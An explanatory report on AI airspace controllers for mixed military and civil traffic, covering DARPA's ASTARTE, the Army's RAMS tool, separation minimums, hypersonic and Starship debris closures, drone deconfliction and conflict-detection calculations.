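# AI airspace controllers for crewed aircraft, drones and hypersonic vehicles: verification, decision authority and failure modes

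## What an AI airspace controller does and which systems exist

An AI airspace controller ("AI controller" in this report) is software that predicts conflicts between flights, proposes or issues changes to keep them apart, and reorders priorities as the situation changes. A human controller is the person responsible for keeping aircraft apart in a volume of airspace. This work is called deconfliction, which means changing routes, levels or times so that flights do not come too close to each other or to weapons fire.

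Civil air traffic control has kept aircraft apart for decades with radar, radio and published rules. Battlefield airspace is different because much of the traffic is shells, rockets and missiles, which share the air with helicopters, jets and a growing number of drones. The crews often belong to different services that use different computers. In *Real-time Airspace Awareness and De-confliction for Future Battles* (2020), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, programme manager Paul Zablocky described the existing method as largely manual, relying on fairly static corridors and zones and on people talking to one another.

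As of October 2026, no publicly documented system separates traffic on its own authority in airspace shared by crewed aircraft, drones and hypersonic vehicles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound). The two closest are US military systems that leave the decisions to people.

### One request for airspace

Take the airspace over an army division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more. Two helicopters are flying north along a corridor. A drone circles over a crossroads, a howitzer battery is firing across the valley, and further back a launcher crew wants to send off a long-range missile two minutes from now. In a US division the request goes to the Joint Air-Ground Integration Center, a cell where Army and Air Force staff coordinate weapons fire with air traffic. (The distances and speeds here are illustrative.)

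The crew needs to reserve a column of air above the launcher, say 4 km across. A reserved volume is a block of airspace closed to other traffic for a stated time. For software to help, the request must give the location, height range, start time and end time as numbers.

The AI controller first has to locate everything else in the sky, using radar tracks, position reports that aircraft send out, and filed plans. This information goes out of date. For example, a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second moves 1.8 km in the 30 seconds after its last report. If a drone's operator has no link to the network, the drone is missing from the controller's data, and the controller cannot detect a conflict with it.

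The controller then predicts when the helicopters will be inside the column. At that speed, helicopters 6 km short of the column will enter it after 100 seconds and leave it after about 167. If their speed is uncertain by 10% either way, they could be inside at any moment between 91 and 185 seconds.

Conflict detection compares those times and places with the separation minimum, the smallest permitted distance between two aircraft, or with the edges of the reserved volume. A launch at 120 seconds is a conflict whichever estimate is used. Software that uses only its best estimate would find no conflict with a launch at 170 seconds, but there is one if the helicopters are slow. Someone has to make a safety decision about how much margin to allow before the software runs.

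Resolution means finding a change that removes the conflict. The crew could launch after 185 seconds, or the helicopters could go round the column or wait short of it. The first option delays the missile, while the other two use more fuel and keep the helicopters within range of enemy fire for longer. Each option also has to go through the conflict check again, because a detour round the missile may cross the howitzers' line of fire.

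In every system described below, a person then gives approval. The traffic keeps moving while the person decides. After a minute and a half, the helicopters are almost at the column, and it is nearly too late to hold them short of it. So an AI controller that offers people choices also needs to withdraw choices that have expired.

In the last step, execution, the launcher crew receives a new time, the helicopter crews receive a new route, and both acknowledge. If only one side gets the message, the approved plan is not being carried out, even if the screen shows that it is. A person or system has to keep monitoring until the missile has left and the column can reopen.

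### Three layers, and where the danger sits

Aviation divides this work into three layers by how far in advance it is done. The strategic layer covers planning before a flight or early in it. The tactical layer covers intervention minutes ahead. The collision-avoidance layer covers last manoeuvres with seconds to go. On airliners, separate onboard equipment handles this layer by giving the pilots an instruction to climb or descend. The missile request above is a tactical problem because the crew asked two minutes ahead. If they had asked an hour earlier, it would have been a strategic problem, and a planner could have drawn the corridor and the launch column so that they didn't cross.

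Layers are useful because each can catch the mistakes of the one before. With weapons fire, the last layer is mostly gone once the gun has fired, because a shell cannot take avoiding action and a helicopter crew in its path will probably never see it coming. Mistakes made by the earlier layers then go uncorrected.

Software that plans traffic flow carries a different risk from software that separates aircraft. Flow software, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration's SMART system, decides how many aircraft enter a piece of airspace, when, and by which general route. Its errors usually cause delays or leave a human controller with too many aircraft to handle. Overloaded controllers make mistakes, but they are still there to separate the traffic. An error in separation software can cause a loss of separation, meaning two aircraft closer than the minimum in every dimension at once, within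 minutes and with only the collision-avoidance layer left. A good record in planning flow is therefore weak evidence that software can separate aircraft safely.

A tool's use, rather than its label, determines whether it is planning software or separation software. A military tool that plans conflict-free flight paths is providing separation if crews fly those paths through airspace with live artillery fire and nobody monitors the spacing afterwards. Anyone approving such a tool should ask what would prevent a collision if the plan were wrong. If little would, the tool is separation software and needs the evidence required of such software.

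### ASTARTE

DARPA launched its Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution (ASTARTE) programme in 2020 with the Army and the Air Force. The programme aimed to produce a continuously updated picture, in space and time, of the airspace above a division operating within reach of enemy air defences. DARPA split the work into algorithms, sensors and a virtual laboratory. The algorithms were to predict conflicts, propose solutions with a risk level for each, and point the sensors where information was becoming sparse. The sensors were to be low-cost and able to track aircraft, weapons in flight and stray balloons. ASTARTE was meant to connect to the services' existing command systems rather than replace them, and to display its picture on screens that people already used.

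Airforce Technology, citing DARPA documents, reported that the planned airspace measured 100 km by 100 km and extended from the ground to 18,000 feet. Work was due to start in earnest in 2021 and end in the third quarter of 2024 with a final demonstration and a handover to the military services.

Early tests concerned data transfer. Shephard Media's *US battle labs assess AI-based programme for airspace deconfliction* covers a 2022 test in which the contractor Raytheon ran its ASTARTE software between a battle laboratory at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and the Army's at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The Air Force considered the test a success once every friendly aircraft track sent from Nellis had arrived at Fort Leavenworth. That transfer is necessary, but it does not show whether the software finds conflicts.

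The most important test took place in late 2022, also at Fort Leavenworth. DARPA (2023) reported that, in a simulated battle, ASTARTE deconflicted friendly missiles, artillery fire, and crewed and uncrewed aircraft while keeping clear of enemy fire. It worked alongside IMPACT, the Army's suite of airspace tools from General Dynamics Mission Systems. IMPACT requested a flight path with constraints such as timing, altitude range, and start and end points, and ASTARTE returned a complete path free of conflicts. Zablocky said complex alternative routes took seconds to create.

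Raytheon's planner routes aeroplanes and helicopters through or around airspace coordinating measures, which are the corridors, zones and closed blocks that staff draw on the map. The missiles and shells therefore seem to have entered the problem mostly as obstacles for aircraft to avoid. DARPA does not describe the software delaying a launch or shifting a gun's firing time to let a helicopter through. That may have happened, but it would be a different and harder capability, because the software would have to weigh one commander's mission against another's. DARPA also did not publish how many conflicts occurred in the simulation or how many the software missed.

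Live testing was supposed to follow in the summer of 2023. The next public account, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE*, describes an experiment at Nellis, which Edwards (2023) also covered on 31 August of that year in *USAF, Army Battle Labs Conduct Joint Experiment on Airspace Awareness Software*. Army and Air Force staff played the part of a division's air-ground cell, working with simulated traffic and with live data from Red Flag, a large Air Force combat exercise. Live data is a harder test than simulation because real tracks drop out and contradict each other, but using it is not the same as controlling live aircraft. The U.S. Air Force describes people assessing a decision aid and does not report that any aircraft at Red Flag changed course on ASTARTE's advice.

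The available results from Nellis are about user acceptance. ASTARTE's new programme manager, Mary Schurgot, said that the players relied much less on older systems than in previous tests and reported a better understanding of how the software did its tasks. To improve that understanding, the developers had made it easier to see how the system generates its options, which is good practice. But people can rely on, and feel they understand, a system that is wrong one time in fifty, and figures on reliance would not show that error rate.

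Raytheon then demonstrated ASTARTE at Project Convergence, the Army's recurring large experiment with new equipment, at Capstone 4 and again at Capstone 5. At Capstone 5, held at Fort Irwin, California, operators used it to generate courses of action for airspace conflicts during strikes with artillery, fixed-wing aircraft and attack helicopters. Raytheon (2025) said that it gave real-time recommendations, saved time and improved decisions compared with manual processes, and that it handled larger scenarios than the year before. The company, which was selling the product, gave no figures to support these claims.

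That announcement, of 6 May 2025, is the last clear public record of ASTARTE. The planned handover date had passed more than seven months earlier, and Raytheon was still giving demonstrations. Public accounts mention neither a unit that has taken the system into service nor a cancellation. Code from programmes like this often ends up in something else under a new name, which could have happened here, though nobody has said so.

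### The Realtime Airspace Management Suite

The Army's current tool is the Realtime Airspace Management Suite (RAMS), a set of applications from several commercial firms. The Army says that development of RAMS began at Capstone 5, where ASTARTE made its last documented appearance. RAMS runs inside Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new shared software for running a battle. The 4th Infantry Division tried RAMS in a series of exercises and then used it at Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in July 2026.

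*When Seconds Count* (Ballew, 2026), an article the Army published on its own website, reports that deconfliction time fell from more than 45 minutes "for a well-trained cell" to under 5 when operators in the division's air-ground cell planned and watched flight corridors and weapons fire on a single screen. RAMS combines control measures, fire plans, friendly unit positions and timelines, then runs what Ballew calls "rapid, physics-based analysis" on them. Ballew never calls it AI. It meets the definition at the top because it predicts conflicts and helps staff remove them, but it may not contain a learned model.

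A large reduction from 45 minutes is easy to believe, since one shared picture ought to save most of that time if staff used to check each flight against each fire mission by phone and map. The reported drop to 5 minutes is harder to assess because Ballew does not say how many requests the figure covers, how hard they were or who timed them. Seven months earlier, after a visit to the same division, The Washington Times (2025) reported that strike decisions had previously taken as long as 20 minutes, a time that covered the airspace, the soldiers on the ground and the weapon itself. Maj. Walt Ange, chief of the division's air-ground cell, told the paper that they had "gone from minutes to, right now, seconds". The broader process thus reportedly took up to 20 minutes, while the narrower one took more than 45, presumably because the procedures and conditions differed. Until someone publishes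 the method, neither number can serve as a baseline for the other.

More importantly, Ballew gives no error rates. An approver would want to know how often the software passed a plan that contained a real conflict, and how often it flagged a conflict that did not exist. The first rate matters more when requests are cleared faster. A cell that clears a request in 5 minutes instead of 45 can clear nine times as many in a shift, and would make nine times as many mistakes if the error rate per request stayed the same. Some of the old 45 minutes was surely waste, but some may have been spent on safety checks, such as a sergeant calling a battery to confirm that it had stopped firing.

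Ballew's account doesn't make clear which traffic was included. He opens by describing real-time airspace management as deconflicting aircraft, drones and artillery together, but near the end he writes of the "planned inclusion" of drones and launched effects, which are small uncrewed craft that a helicopter or vehicle releases to scout, jam or strike. Both are to be fully included as the underlying network matures. The division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, had said at an earlier exercise that the division wanted helicopters and drones to operate without conflict, according to the U.S. Army's *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4*. By July that still seems to have been partly a goal, so the headline figure of 5 minutes may describe the easier traffic.

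Capstone 6 was a serious trial, with about 10,000 participants and a dedicated opposing force over ten days in desert heat. But it mixed live and simulated activity, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, and Ballew does not say which parts of the air traffic were real. RAMS also depends on other programs, because an airspace tool can route helicopters around a shell only if another program supplies the shell's path. At the December 2025 exercise that The Washington Times attended, the new artillery application could not yet calculate all the missions that the division wanted to fire.

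The Army is going ahead with plans to replace its older airspace software with RAMS. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) quotes Ellis calling the parent system "functional but not optimized" and reports that I Corps, the headquarters for soldiers in the Indo-Pacific, will get it next. In October the Army awarded nine firms a one-year total of $93.6 million to write applications for the system, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Military Times, 2026). One of the nine is General Dynamics Mission Systems, whose tools ASTARTE worked with in 2022. It is not public which of the firms, if any, will work on airspace.

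### Whether anything handles all the traffic together

The U.S. Army reports a field demonstration with crewed aircraft and artillery. DARPA's simulated battle in 2022 also included drones and missiles, as did later exercises in which people reviewed recommendations. The Army also reports that in May 2026 its 25th Infantry Division linked sensors, weapons and airspace management on one data platform while working simultaneously from Hawaii, the Philippines and the continental United States. This demonstrated the data sharing that an AI controller needs, but not the ability to keep traffic separated. Letting software issue changes to this mix of traffic without a person's approval remains a proposal, and no one running these programmes claims to have done it.

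No AI airspace controller exists for hypersonic vehicles, and no simulation includes them by name. ASTARTE's planned airspace stopped at 18,000 feet, far below where such vehicles spend most of their flight, so they would pass through it only during ascent or descent. Speed is the bigger problem. At five times the speed of sound, a vehicle covers more than 400 km in 5 minutes, about four times the width of ASTARTE's airspace. A cell that needs most of those 5 minutes to clear a request cannot manage such a vehicle tactically once it is flying. It can only close the right block of air beforehand and move all other traffic out, so safety depends almost entirely on how large the block is and how long it stays closed.

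## Setting separation rules for aircraft, drones and hypersonic vehicles

An AI controller can detect conflicts only after someone has defined the minimum safe distance between aircraft. Airliners under radar control must usually be at least 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. These minimums suit aircraft that fly at around 250 metres per second, appear on radar every few seconds and turn when a human controller asks. Drones, shells and hypersonic vehicles each fail to meet at least one of those conditions, so anyone writing rules for mixed traffic has to return to the reasoning behind the minimums.

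### Where a separation minimum comes from

Suppose two airliners fly side by side, 5 nautical miles apart, and one mistakenly turns 30 degrees towards the other. The gap shrinks at 125 metres per second, so it must be wide enough at the start to give someone time to notice the error and turn the aircraft back.

If the radar can misplace each aircraft by 500 metres, 1 km of the gap may not exist. A long-range radar sweeps about every 12 seconds and needs two sweeps to tell a real turn from a noisy track, during which the gap shrinks by 3 km. If the human controller and the pilot then need 15 seconds to speak, understand and start turning, the gap shrinks by another 1.9 km. An airliner banked at 25 degrees flies a circle of about 14 km radius, so it drifts 1.8 km closer while it turns back to its old heading. The total is 7.7 km, which leaves about 1.5 km of the gap.

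The 5-mile minimum owes much to the limits of early radars and was not derived from this exact calculation, but any proposed minimum has to pass a similar one. Near airports, where radars sweep faster and aircraft fly more slowly, controllers commonly use 3 nautical miles. An AI controller that detected the wrong turn 5 seconds sooner would save about 600 metres, but the airliner could not turn any more tightly.

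### The target level of safety

That sum deals with one mistake by one aircraft. To set a minimum for a whole airspace, analysts estimate how often errors will add up to a collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, defines collision risk as the number of mid-air accidents to expect in a given volume, over a given number of flight hours, because planned separation failed, as an ICAO paper on Middle East airspace explains. For aircraft stacked 1,000 feet apart, the estimate is roughly:

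accidents per flight hour ≈ (passes directly above or below another aircraft per flight hour) × (chance that the vertical gap has gone during a pass)

The calculated accident rate must be below the target level of safety, the highest rate that the authorities accept. ICAO's en-route target for mid-air collisions is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour per dimension, or one in 200 million flight hours, according to *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a guide to setting such targets. "Per dimension" means that analysts apply the figure separately to sideways, along-track and vertical spacing. In ICAO's *BOBASMA Horizontal Safety Monitoring Report*, India's airports authority and the Indian Statistical Institute used this target to test sideways and along-track spacing over the Bay of Bengal, the Arabian Sea and the Indian Ocean. Vertical spacing also has a stricter target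 of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for technical faults alone, such as a faulty altimeter, which leaves some room for human mistakes.

Rare, large errors decide the result. Take two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, each with a position error whose standard deviation is 1 km. If the combined error follows the bell curve, the chance that it swallows the gap is about 3 in 100 billion. If it has the same spread but follows a double-exponential curve, which allows for more large errors, the chance is about 5 in 100,000. That is more than a million times higher, and the data from ordinary days may not reveal which curve is right. An approver should ask which one the AI controller assumes. (Proving that the target is met is a job for verification, before the software handles traffic.)

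The existing targets are not adequate for airspace shared by crewed aircraft, drones and hypersonic vehicles. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* finds many gaps and inconsistencies between them even for ordinary aviation. A limit per flight hour is also awkward for a vehicle that crosses 1,000 km in 11 minutes and flies a few times a year. A limit per flight makes more sense, and launch regulators already use one.

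### The arithmetic at Mach 5

A vehicle flying at Mach 5 at an altitude of 30 km travels about 1,510 metres per second. Turn radius grows with the square of speed, so a level turn at 2 g (lift equal to twice the vehicle's weight) has a radius of about 134 km.

| | Airliner | Mach 5 vehicle at 30 km |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 250 m/s | 1,510 m/s |
| Time to cross 5 nautical miles | 37 s | 6 s |
| Distance between radar updates 12 s apart | 3 km | 18 km |
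| Turn radius | 14 km (25° bank) | 134 km (2 g) |
| Gap used up by a 30° wrong turn | 7.7 km | 48 km |

The last row repeats the earlier calculation for a hypersonic vehicle, with the same radar and reaction times. A minimum that leaves a small margin for an airliner would have to be more than five times as large for this vehicle. The vehicle could also cross the 5-mile zone around an aircraft between two radar sweeps, so the screen would never show it inside the limit.

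A Mach 5 vehicle turning at 2 g could move 5 nautical miles sideways in about 33 seconds, roughly half the time an airliner needs, but it would cover 50 km while doing so. A hypersonic glider has no engine to recover the speed it loses in the turn, and a weapon on its way to a target is unlikely to follow instructions from air traffic control.

Other traffic therefore has to move out of the hypersonic vehicle's way. The vehicle cruises some 18 km above airliners, so it endangers them only when it climbs, descends or breaks up. An airliner in the middle of a strip that extends 48 km to either side needs more than 3 minutes to fly out, and the vehicle covers about 290 km in that time. If the vehicle's flight is only a few hundred kilometres long, the controller would have to instruct the airliner before launch.

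Higher up, some of the other traffic can't get out of a hypersonic vehicle's way in time. *Higher Airspace Operations (HAO)* (2026), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists long-endurance drones at 18 to 30 km and balloons at 20 to 40 km, altitudes where a Mach 5 vehicle would cruise. A solar-powered drone flying at 30 metres per second would need 27 minutes to clear the same strip, and a balloon drifts with the wind. Planners therefore have to route the hypersonic vehicle around this traffic before it takes off.

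### Fixed volumes, moving volumes and debris areas

Rocket launches are the closest precedent in current operations. A rocket is fast, climbs steeply, takes no instructions from air traffic control and sometimes explodes above other aircraft. *Airspace Management Considerations for Space Launch Activities* (2026), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alert to airlines and pilots, describes the two kinds of reserved airspace the agency uses to protect aircraft. The FAA announces an aircraft hazard area in advance and keeps traffic out of it during the launch or re-entry. A debris response area takes effect only if the vehicle breaks up, and controllers then turn aircraft away from it.

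Airlines currently stay out of the closed airspace for the whole launch window, which can last several hours for a launch of a few minutes. A moving volume would instead close each stretch of air shortly before the vehicle arrived and reopen it shortly after. CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, reports in *Ensuring the success of higher airspace operations* that SpaceX supports a move in this direction.

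A fixed volume still protects other aircraft if tracking fails, because they have already left it. A moving volume depends on live tracking and a link to every nearby aircraft, so it needs a larger fixed closure as a backup. A debris area doesn't disrupt other traffic when the flight goes well, but it works only if aircraft can leave before the debris reaches them.

A volume activated after a failure has to be small enough for aircraft to leave in time and large enough to protect them, according to a study of failed launches (Larson, 2019). Slides on the same work, *Protecting Aircraft in Real-time from a Launch or Re-entry Failure* (Larson, 2018), report that in many failures the debris takes long enough to fall to give controllers useful time, and that the danger area is often smaller than 10 by 30 miles. Break-ups in the upper atmosphere spread debris over the largest areas. Among the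 hardest cases for timing were winged or lifting vehicles that fail during re-entry between 100,000 and 200,000 feet (30 to 61 km), because the wreckage is already heading down. Hypersonic gliders fly in much the same band, so a volume activated only after failure looks like a poor main safeguard against their debris.

### Starship in 2025

These ideas were tested over the Caribbean on 16 January 2025, when SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, broke up while climbing on its seventh test flight. The FAA's *Order JO 1000.45* had added debris response areas to the agency's risk policy only two months earlier. Controllers in Miami first heard about the explosion from pilots who could see it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Newser's *SpaceX Explosion Left Airliners With Tough Choices*. The FAA then closed an area hundreds of miles long.

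ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reconstructed the event from flight data and recordings. At least 11 aircraft were inside the area, and they took up to 15 minutes to leave. The FAA kept the area closed for another 71 minutes while other flights circled and burned fuel. An Iberia crew with 283 people aboard told controllers they couldn't wait and crossed the debris area at their own risk. A SpaceX executive later said the debris had taken "hours" to come down. If so, the FAA reopened the airspace too early, though the last pieces may have been too light to be dangerous.

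The closure itself created danger. Controllers had to resolve at least one near-conflict between aircraft as they cleared the area, and an FAA report described the extra workload as a "potential extreme safety risk", according to Newser. The debris area also stopped at the edge of US-controlled airspace, leaving some airspace over international waters unprotected. In its alert a year later, the FAA confirmed that it still does not issue debris areas in oceanic airspace or beyond radar cover.

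For the eighth flight, in March, the FAA sent pilots the coordinates of the debris areas an hour and 40 minutes before lift-off. When that Starship also exploded, the agency activated the areas in under two minutes. At least five aircraft were inside and left within minutes. The FAA reopened the airspace about half an hour later, after the Space Force told it that all the debris was down. But the Space Force later told ProPublica that it had relied on computer modelling and had not tracked the debris in real time.

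The FAA changed its approach before the ninth flight, in May, moving the launch to a quieter hour and closing a corridor that extended 1,600 nautical miles from the pad. It expected the closure to affect at least 175 flights. The booster exploded, and this time the agency had to divert one aircraft and hold another for 24 minutes. It reported that no debris fell outside the closed area.

These flights ought to be ideal test cases for debris software, but developers can check their models only against the closures, not against where the debris fell. ProPublica's *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* reported in October 2026 that the FAA had refused to release SpaceX's estimates of those locations.

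### How much risk the FAA accepts

The FAA draws hazard areas to keep an aircraft's chance of a casualty-causing collision with debris below one in a million, while its air traffic arm aims for one in a billion, according to training slides in the FAA's *Airspace Integration*. A 2018 ICAO working paper argued that closing enough airspace to reach the stricter figure would severely reduce the system's capacity. Under a compromise called "acceptable level of risk", the FAA let a limited number of aircraft cross the outer parts of hazard areas and kept the most dangerous parts closed.

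Head (2026) reports in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy* that the limit was 6,412 aircraft crossings a year, which gave the FAA 95% confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. At that rate, about 513,000 aircraft would cross in 80 years, so a 5% chance of an accident is about one in 10 million per crossing. The FAA abolished the limit in a memo of 8 June 2026. Aircraft had used only about 30% of it, but officials had estimated that 640 launches and re-entries a year would exhaust it.

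US policy is to reach 1,000 launches a year by 2030, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The FAA expects 10,000 by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. As a crude projection, if crossings grow in step with launches and each stays as risky as the old limit implied, the chance of a fatal accident over 80 years is about 8% at the lower rate and 55% at the higher one. Airspace closures for SpaceX's well-proven Falcon rocket have been shrinking, which should help, but Starship carries ten times as much propellant.

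Rules on when an operator must destroy a failing rocket also affect how much airspace must be closed. Larson described a rocket whose first stage kept thrusting, unguided, for 8 seconds after the second stage exploded, and argued for abort criteria that would stop a failed vehicle from powering back down towards aircraft. In November 2026 the FAA proposed letting operators switch off their abort systems during certain phases of flight. This could enlarge the danger area, depending on which phases the final rule allows.

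Airspace closures continue. According to iXBT's *Обломки Starship задержали авиарейсы на западном побережье США* (2026), authorities briefly delayed flights to and from Hawaii on 13 November 2026 for fear of debris from another Starship test, and no damage was reported.

### What a larger volume costs

In a hypothetical example, a Mach 5 vehicle flies along a corridor 1,000 km long and 100 km wide, which 120 airliners cross every hour, evenly spread. The example allows 15 minutes to clear the corridor (as on Starship's seventh flight), 11 minutes for the vehicle to pass and 30 minutes for debris (as on the eighth). The real number of flights can be higher. La Nación's *Los cohetes de SpaceX están creando un nuevo dolor de cabeza* (2026) reports that, according to FAA assessments, some Starship launches could in theory affect up to 200 flights an hour in heavy traffic.

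| Method | Minutes closed | Flights affected |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corridor, two-hour launch window | 176 | 352 |
| Whole corridor, fixed launch time | 56 | 112 |
| Ten 100 km blocks, closed in turn | 46 each | 92 |
| Debris area only, no failure | 0 | 0 |

Fixing the launch time saves 240 flights. The moving volume saves only another 20, because the vehicle passes so quickly that the margins before and after it make up nearly all of the closure. The moving volume would help much more with a slow drone crossing the same corridor. For hypersonic vehicles, effort is better spent on launching punctually and knowing sooner when the debris has landed.

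The debris-only option appears to cause no disruption to air traffic unless a vehicle breaks up. An airliner takes about 7 minutes to cross the corridor's 100 km width, so 13 airliners would be inside at any moment. Doubling the width would put 26 inside and double the time an aircraft in the middle needs to escape. Doubling the corridor's length would roughly double the number of flights affected by any advance closure.

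### Rules above ordinary traffic

Airliners rarely fly above about 45,000 feet, and regulators generally use "higher airspace" to mean everything above 55,000 feet. This airspace has no agreed upper limit, according to EASA's *Higher Airspace Operations (HAO) Literature Review Final Report*.

Europe has no dedicated rules for hypersonic flight. As of January 2026, national authorities were handling each flight case by case, and EASA was working on a draft framework in a project that runs until September 2027. The draft will then go out for consultation, so binding rules will come later. EASA says the framework is meant to cover supersonic and hypersonic transports. Military operations are outside the agency's remit, so the rules would not cover hypersonic missiles.

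In the United States, the airspace in which controllers separate all traffic ends at 60,000 feet. In 2020, the FAA published a non-binding concept for the airspace above that, under which operators would share their plans and mostly handle separation themselves. CANSO proposes something similar across borders, with "cooperative zones" in which operators share in real time the volumes of airspace they plan to use, and it plans a first international exercise next. It also warns that altimeters based on air pressure become less reliable at these heights, so the usual 1,000 feet of vertical spacing can't simply carry over.

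Hypersonic test flights avoid these problems by using closed ranges. Sandia, a US national laboratory, has built and flown hypersonic vehicles for more than 30 years. When it launched a research coalition on autonomy, it said that planning a single test took weeks and that it hoped AI could produce a flight plan in minutes for a person to approve. That would speed up planning but not clearing the airspace. On Starship's seventh flight, it took 15 minutes to move 11 aircraft out of the way, even though their crews could see why they had to hurry.

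### Drones

Small drones are slow, but there may be thousands of them, and no human controller can talk to each one. The industry therefore plans their separation before take-off. Operators file their flights through competing service providers, and the technical standard ASTM F3548 sets out how those providers avoid assigning the same airspace to two flights at the same time.

A provider describes each flight as one or more four-dimensional volumes, meaning blocks of air with edges, a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time. It asks a shared directory which other providers have plans nearby at that time. The directory holds only pointers and version codes, so the provider fetches the details directly from those providers. If its volumes overlap those of a flight with equal or higher priority, it normally has to change its own plan. It then files the plan along with the version codes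 of every plan it checked, and the directory rejects the filing if any of those plans has changed since. This prevents two providers from booking the same block at the same time after each found it empty.

This strategic deconfliction covers only participants. The directory does not list a helicopter at 200 feet or a drone whose owner never filed. If a drone strays from its volume, its provider has to warn the others, but the standard has no central controller to turn aircraft away. An AI controller could use these volumes as input, but it would still need to track everything else itself.

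The US has been slow to finalize rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Most commercial operators need an individual waiver for these flights (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace the waivers with a standard approval process for flights at or below 400 feet (Inside Unmanned Systems, *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*). The agency sent the final text to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), and it was still under review on 3 December, four days before a statutory deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

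In much low-level airspace, the FAA's proposal would have let drones keep right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. This provision is disputed, and the final rule could keep or drop it, so a developer would be wise to make right of way a configurable setting.

In Europe, EASA has proposed letting states start with fewer compulsory drone services where traffic is too thin to need deconfliction in space and time, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category*. That is sensible as long as someone keeps measuring the traffic, because it may grow after the authorities designate an area.

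### Shells and missiles

The simplest way to protect aircraft from artillery is to close a box from the ground to above the top of the shell's arc, all the way from gun to target, but this closes a lot of airspace that aircraft could safely use. A shell fired at 45 degrees to a range of 20 km would, ignoring air resistance, peak at 5 km and land after 64 seconds. If the rules require 500 metres of vertical clearance, a helicopter at 150 metres has to avoid only the 700 metres nearest the gun and the 700 metres nearest the target, plus a margin for error, and can pass under the rest of the arc. A jet at 5 km has to avoid the middle 6 km.

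A trajectory-based closure reserves a tube around the predicted path while the guns are firing and leaves the rest of the box open. Closures for unguided missiles work much the same way. For a guided missile, planners have to close all the airspace it could reach after a turn or a motor failure, so the tube widens with distance from the launcher and may end up no smaller than the box.

The tube is accurate only if the airspace software has correct data on the gun's position, the target, the propellant charge, the firing angle and the time. If any of these is missing, the AI controller should use the full box instead. Shells can also fall short, and crews can fire at a steeper angle than planned. Either error can send a shell through air that the tube leaves open to helicopters but the box would have kept empty.

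## Choosing a method for detecting and resolving conflicts

Once the separation rules are written as numbers, an AI controller has to find the pairs of flights that will come too close and then choose what to change. Most methods find the pairs with the same short calculation but differ in how they choose the change.

### The closest-approach calculation

Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, give the standard version for two aircraft that hold their speed and direction:

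time of closest approach: t = (v · x) ÷ |v|²

distance at that time: d = |x − vt|

time of loss of separation: t − √(R² − d²) ÷ |v|

Here x is B's position minus A's, v is A's velocity minus B's, and R is the separation minimum. The dot means the product of the eastward parts plus the product of the northward parts. The pair is in conflict if d is smaller than R and the loss of separation comes within the software's look-ahead time.

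Suppose A starts at the origin and flies east at 250 metres per second. B starts 40 km east and 38 km north of A, at the same level, and flies south at 250 metres per second. Then x is (40,000, 38,000) metres and v is (250, 250) metres per second, so t is 19,500,000 ÷ 125,000, or 156 seconds. By then each aircraft has flown 39 km, which puts B 1 km east and 1 km south of A, so they pass 1.4 km apart. If the minimum separation is 5 nautical miles, they lose separation 26 seconds earlier, at about 130 seconds.

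A 1,000-foot climb at 1,500 feet per minute takes 40 seconds, so it must begin by about 90 seconds. If the human controller and the pilot need 15 seconds to give and obey the instruction, the AI controller has to decide by 75 seconds. A could also turn left to pass behind B with 5 nautical miles to spare. Ignoring the time spent turning, it would need to turn 17 degrees if it turned at once, or 32 degrees if it waited until 75 seconds.

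The formula assumes straight paths, so it fails for a shell on an arc or a glider in a long turn. For those, the software has to step through the predicted paths and measure the distance between the vehicles at each moment. The formula can also miss a conflict that a planned turn would cause, so Rahman and colleagues suggest running the same test on an aircraft's intended new velocity before it changes course.

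### From a yes or no to a probability

An aircraft's actual position always differs somewhat from its calculated position. *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight* (Paielli and Erzberger, NASA, 1996) gives a method for converting that error into a probability of conflict. Airliners in cruise usually hold a constant airspeed, so an unexpected wind puts them steadily further ahead of or behind their calculated position. According to Paielli and Erzberger, this along-track error typically grows by 0.25 nautical miles per minute. The sideways error stays at roughly 0.5 to 1 nautical mile because the flight computer keeps steering the aircraft back to its route.

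In the worked example, each aircraft's along-track error has a standard deviation of 0.65 nautical miles after 156 seconds. With a sideways error of 1 nautical mile, the error in their relative position is √(0.65² + 1²), or about 1.2 nautical miles. The predicted miss of 0.8 nautical miles is so far inside the 5-mile limit that the probability of conflict is 99.98%. The answer is less clear further ahead, or for pairs that should pass just outside the limit:

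| Predicted miss distance | 2.6 minutes ahead | 10 minutes ahead | 20 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 nautical miles (the worked example) | 99.98% | 93% | 67% |
| 6 nautical miles | 20% | 36% | 41% |
| 10 nautical miles | under 0.01% | 3% | 16% |

A yes-or-no check reports no conflict between two aircraft predicted to pass 6 nautical miles apart. But less than three minutes before their closest approach, they still have a one-in-five chance of coming closer than the separation minimum.

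Someone therefore has to choose the probability at which the AI controller acts. At 20 minutes, the controller would move only the first pair with a threshold of 50%, but both pairs with a threshold of 40%. Early changes are gentler and use less fuel, but more of them turn out to be unnecessary, and each one can create a new conflict.

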